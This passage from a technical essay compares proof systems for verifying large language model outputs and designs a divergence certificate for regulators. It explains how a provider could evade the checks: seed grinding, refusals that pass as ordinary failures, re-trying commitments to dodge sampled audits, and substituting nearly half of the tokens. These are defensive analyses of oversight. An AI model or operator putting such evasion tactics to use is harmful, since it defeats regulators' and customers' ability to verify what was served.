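Even with a perfect source of randomness, a company can shift the output distribution if it can try many seeds and keep one output. With G seeds, the max-divergence can reach up to ln G by the counting bound, or 6.9 nats for 1,000 seeds.

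Retries can look like ordinary failures. Solberg describes a server that refuses requests until the customer's new nonce gives a seed the company wants. If the server answers a share a of the attempts for a given prompt, no output can become more than 1/a times as likely among the answers. The log of that limit is 0.01 nats when the server answers 99% of attempts and 6.9 nats when it answers one in 1,000. The customer can therefore bound the shift by counting refusals for each prompt. Solberg also suggests sending nonces only after the server has committed to answer, so that a missing reply is a breach of the agreement.

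Even an honest prover sometimes has to refuse, because Sable's version of the model is undefined on inputs that push an intermediate value out of range. If the weights are open, the customer can run the calculation and confirm that this happened.

In *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), another proof system, the provider contributes its own nonce. The system's guarantees don't cover a provider that tries many values of this nonce. The provider could be made to commit to its nonce before it sees the customer's, but it could still refuse to answer once it knew the seed, so someone would have to count refusals here too.

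### What the systems of autumn 2026 prove

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve in November. Anthropic tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active for each token. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that one H100 GPU proves about 110 tokens per second, and that a proof for a 1,024-token request takes 17 seconds to check on an ordinary processor. The company needs 39 minutes to commit to the weights, and can then prove about 16 million requests. *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the only earlier proof of the same model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens. At FlashProve's speed, 1,000 tokens take about nine seconds.

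FlashProve hides the weights. According to Solberg's comparison, its default proof covers only one token, the one the model ranks as most likely after a given window of text. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but against a looser standard than being the most likely. Neither setting checks random sampling, and a reply that the company cut short passes as a shorter reply. The default proof is good evidence of which model is running, but it does not constrain how the company chose the rest of the plan.

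Anthropic's team also proved the protocol's main security properties in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Pogorelec notes that the paper, the Lean version and the running code may not match exactly, and that people still have to compare them.

Sable checks much more, with one proof covering every generated token, the sampling from the seed and the stopping rule. For the model Qwen2.5-32B, proving a 4,096-token sequence takes 92.5 seconds on one GPU and costs about 6.4 cents. Proofs for the three models that Solberg tested are 106 to 477 megabytes.

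Lim and Yong's system, Sampled Layerwise Proofs, saves work by proving only part of the calculation. The company divides a run into chunks, roughly two per layer, and commits to the values that pass between them. The challenge then selects a few chunks for full proofs. The chunk that takes in the prompt and the chunk that produces the answer are always proved. For Llama-2-70B, proving those two and three of the other 161 took 21 minutes. If exactly one of the 161 was false, the chance of selecting it was 3/161, or 1.9%. If the company made the same kind of change every time, 160 independent audits would catch it with 95% probability, but a single altered plan would probably go undetected.

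When the challenge depends only on the company's own commitments, the company can try different commitments until the challenge selects chunks that don't expose a fabrication. Each try took 12.5 milliseconds with GPT-2. Even if the selected chunks exposed a fabrication 99% of the time, the company would need only about 100 tries, or just over a second. Lim and Yong therefore want an outside service to accept exactly one set of commitments per request before anyone knows the challenge.

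FlashProve-Next works with the provider's normal floating-point software, while the other three systems require a whole-number version of the model. It records the values from the real run and later checks a random selection of calculations and tokens, allowing for the rounding error of each operation. It rejected none of the 1.85 million blocks of matrix calculations from honest runs. Song ran limited tests on models with up to 30 billion parameters but reports proofs with the full number of samples only for models with up to 0.6 billion.

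| System | Largest model in the tests | What one proof checks | Cost of proving | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | 400 billion parameters | One most-likely token, by default | 70–95 times normal GPU time | How the company chose the other tokens |
| Sable | About 32 billion | Every token, the sampling and the stopping rule | 41–50 times the computation itself | Nothing within the whole-number model |
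| Sampled Layerwise Proofs | 70 billion | The first and last chunks and a random few others | 21 minutes for one run | Any chunk that the challenge did not select |
| FlashProve-Next | 30 billion in a limited test, 0.6 billion with the full number of samples | A random selection of calculations and tokens | 450 seconds of GPU time for the 0.6-billion model | Just under half of the tokens, by default |

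Proofs take so much computing that few companies would prove every reply. A regulator could instead pick 1% of replies at random after the company has delivered them. With FlashProve or Sable, proving that 1% would take less computing than generating all the replies.

### What a tolerance of one half leaves

FlashProve-Next's tolerance comes from checking only a sample of tokens. If half of the tokens break the sampling rule, 105 random checks miss all of them with probability 2^(−105). Even a provider that tries 2^64 different proofs has only about a one in two trillion chance of passing. But Song states that the system guarantees nothing if slightly fewer than half of the tokens break the rule. At the default setting, a provider can substitute just under half of the tokens in every response and still pass.

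In a plan of 1,000 tokens, that lets the company choose 499 of them. If the base has the 1% uniform floor described earlier, each substituted token can add up to 16.1 nats to the log density ratio, or about 8,000 in total. Without a floor, the ratio has no limit. If the tolerance is lowered to 10%, proving takes 6.6 times as much work, and the substitutions can still add about 1,600 nats.

One token may be enough to turn "repair the pump" into "bypass the valve". To rule out a single substitution among 1,000 tokens, the system would have to check all of them, as Sable already does. FlashProve-Next therefore cannot enforce a divergence limit at its default tolerance. It is designed to catch providers that save money by running a cheaper model, and a provider that does this for a whole response fails far more than half of the checks.

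### The proved model is not quite the original

Floating-point results can change with the hardware and the batch, so Sable, FlashProve and Sampled Layerwise Proofs each convert the original model into one that uses only whole numbers, and the proof covers the converted model. On a standard set of Wikipedia articles, Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B had the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions. For Sampled Layerwise Proofs with the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama, the figure was about 85%. FlashProve's version of Llama 4 Maverick disagreed with the 16-bit model at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another.

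A valid proof doesn't guarantee that the converted model works well. In early tests by Lim and Yong, the conversion kept too few digits of some intermediate values, and TinyLlama wrote nonsense. The proof system would have certified that nonsense as the correct output of the committed weights.

The agreement rates can't be converted into a divergence. If the original model gives "repair" and "replace" probabilities of 0.50 and 0.49, and the converted model swaps them, the most likely token changes but the KL is only 0.0002 nats. If the probability of "repair" falls from 0.98 to 0.60, the KL is far larger even though the most likely token stays the same. Solberg also reports that the converted model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, is 8.3% higher, so its log probability for human-written text is lower by an average of 0.08 nats per token. That difference isn't the KL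 between the two models either, because neither model generated the text.

An engineer who has both models can estimate the gap in the usual way, by sampling from the converted model and averaging the log density ratio. If the company also selects among outputs, the total is

KL(Q‖original) = KL(Q‖converted) + E[ln P_converted(y)/P_original(y)]

where E is the average over the outputs that the company returns. Selection can make the last term larger. A best-of-64 program might favour exactly those plans that the conversion made more likely, so the engineer should measure this term on returned plans. The result is still an estimate and not a certificate.

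Sable's sampling rule never picks a token less than about 1/8,000 as likely as the top one. The KL divergence of the original model from the converted one is therefore infinite, while the divergence in the other direction can be finite.

A regulator can avoid the gap by declaring the converted model to be the base. The company then has to serve the converted model, and experience with the original model becomes weaker evidence of how often the base causes harm.

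### A certificate without any densities

A proved draw, a seed from outside and a limit on the number of candidates can be combined into an upper limit on divergence. For the pumping station's best-of-64 program, it could work like this:

1. The company commits to the weights of the base model, and the regulator confirms that they are the right ones.
2. The company registers the customer's prompt and promises to answer it. Only then does the customer reveal a nonce, or a beacon publish a value.
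3. That value determines 64 seeds. Seed number i is the hash of the value, the prompt and i.
4. The company generates up to 64 plans, chooses among them however it likes, and returns one plan with its number.
5. It proves that the plan is the model's output for that seed, and that the number is between 1 and 64.

The company doesn't have to prove anything about the other 63 plans or the scores. At most 64 plans could pass the check, so the best-of-64 limits of 4.16 nats for max-divergence and 3.17 nats for KL apply. At Sable's price, one proof for a sequence of 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents, while proving all 64 plans would cost about $4.10. If the company can get ten nonces for the same prompt, the limit on max-divergence rises to ln 640, or 6.46 nats.

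Neither the company nor the regulator has to compute Q(y) or P(y) or assume anything about rare outputs. Harmful plans can be at most 64 times as common as under the base, apart from the negligible chance of a false proof. This bound holds only if the company proves that every plan was drawn as claimed. If a regulator checks only 10,000 random plans and all of them pass, it can be 99% confident that at most 0.046% of plans were not drawn as claimed, but all of those could be harmful.

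The base in this certificate must be the committed program with a random seed. A 256-bit seed can lead to at most 2^256 different plans for a given prompt. If plans have about 2,000 nats of entropy under ideal sampling, the seeded program is more than 1,800 nats away from the ideal distribution, even though no feasible test could tell the two apart. Harm rates measured on either one hold for the other as long as a feasible test can recognize the harm.

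The certificate also depends on the prompt. If the company adds hidden instructions, the certificate proves a draw from a different distribution. Sable requires the customer to receive the full input, including any system prompt. FlashProve-Next lets the company keep its system prompt secret but includes it in the commitment, so a regulator would have to treat the model and the hidden prompt together as the base. Neither system can prove that information from an outside tool, such as a pressure reading, is true.

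None of the four systems provides the whole certificate, but most of its parts exist:

| Part | State in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Commitment to the weights | Available for open and closed models |
| Proof of a whole sampled reply | Sable, for open-weight models |
| The same proof with hidden weights | Missing at full strength: FlashProve does not check sampling, and FlashProve-Next tolerates substitutions |
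| Seed that the company cannot choose | Customer nonces in Sable; beacons need an outside service |
| Limit on the number of candidates | Not implemented, but it needs only numbered seeds |
| Record of refusals and retries | Left to whoever runs the service |
| Distance from the original model | Agreement rates and test scores, with no certified limit |

Numbered seeds should be easy to add to Sable, which already derives separate random numbers for several sequences from one nonce. Hiding the weights is harder. Solberg plans to wrap each proof in a second, zero-knowledge proof that the first is valid, but has built only the first components. The wrapping would also make the final proof smaller. Until someone finishes such a system, a regulator who wants this certificate for a closed model needs to have access to the weights and rerun the returned plan with its numbered seed.
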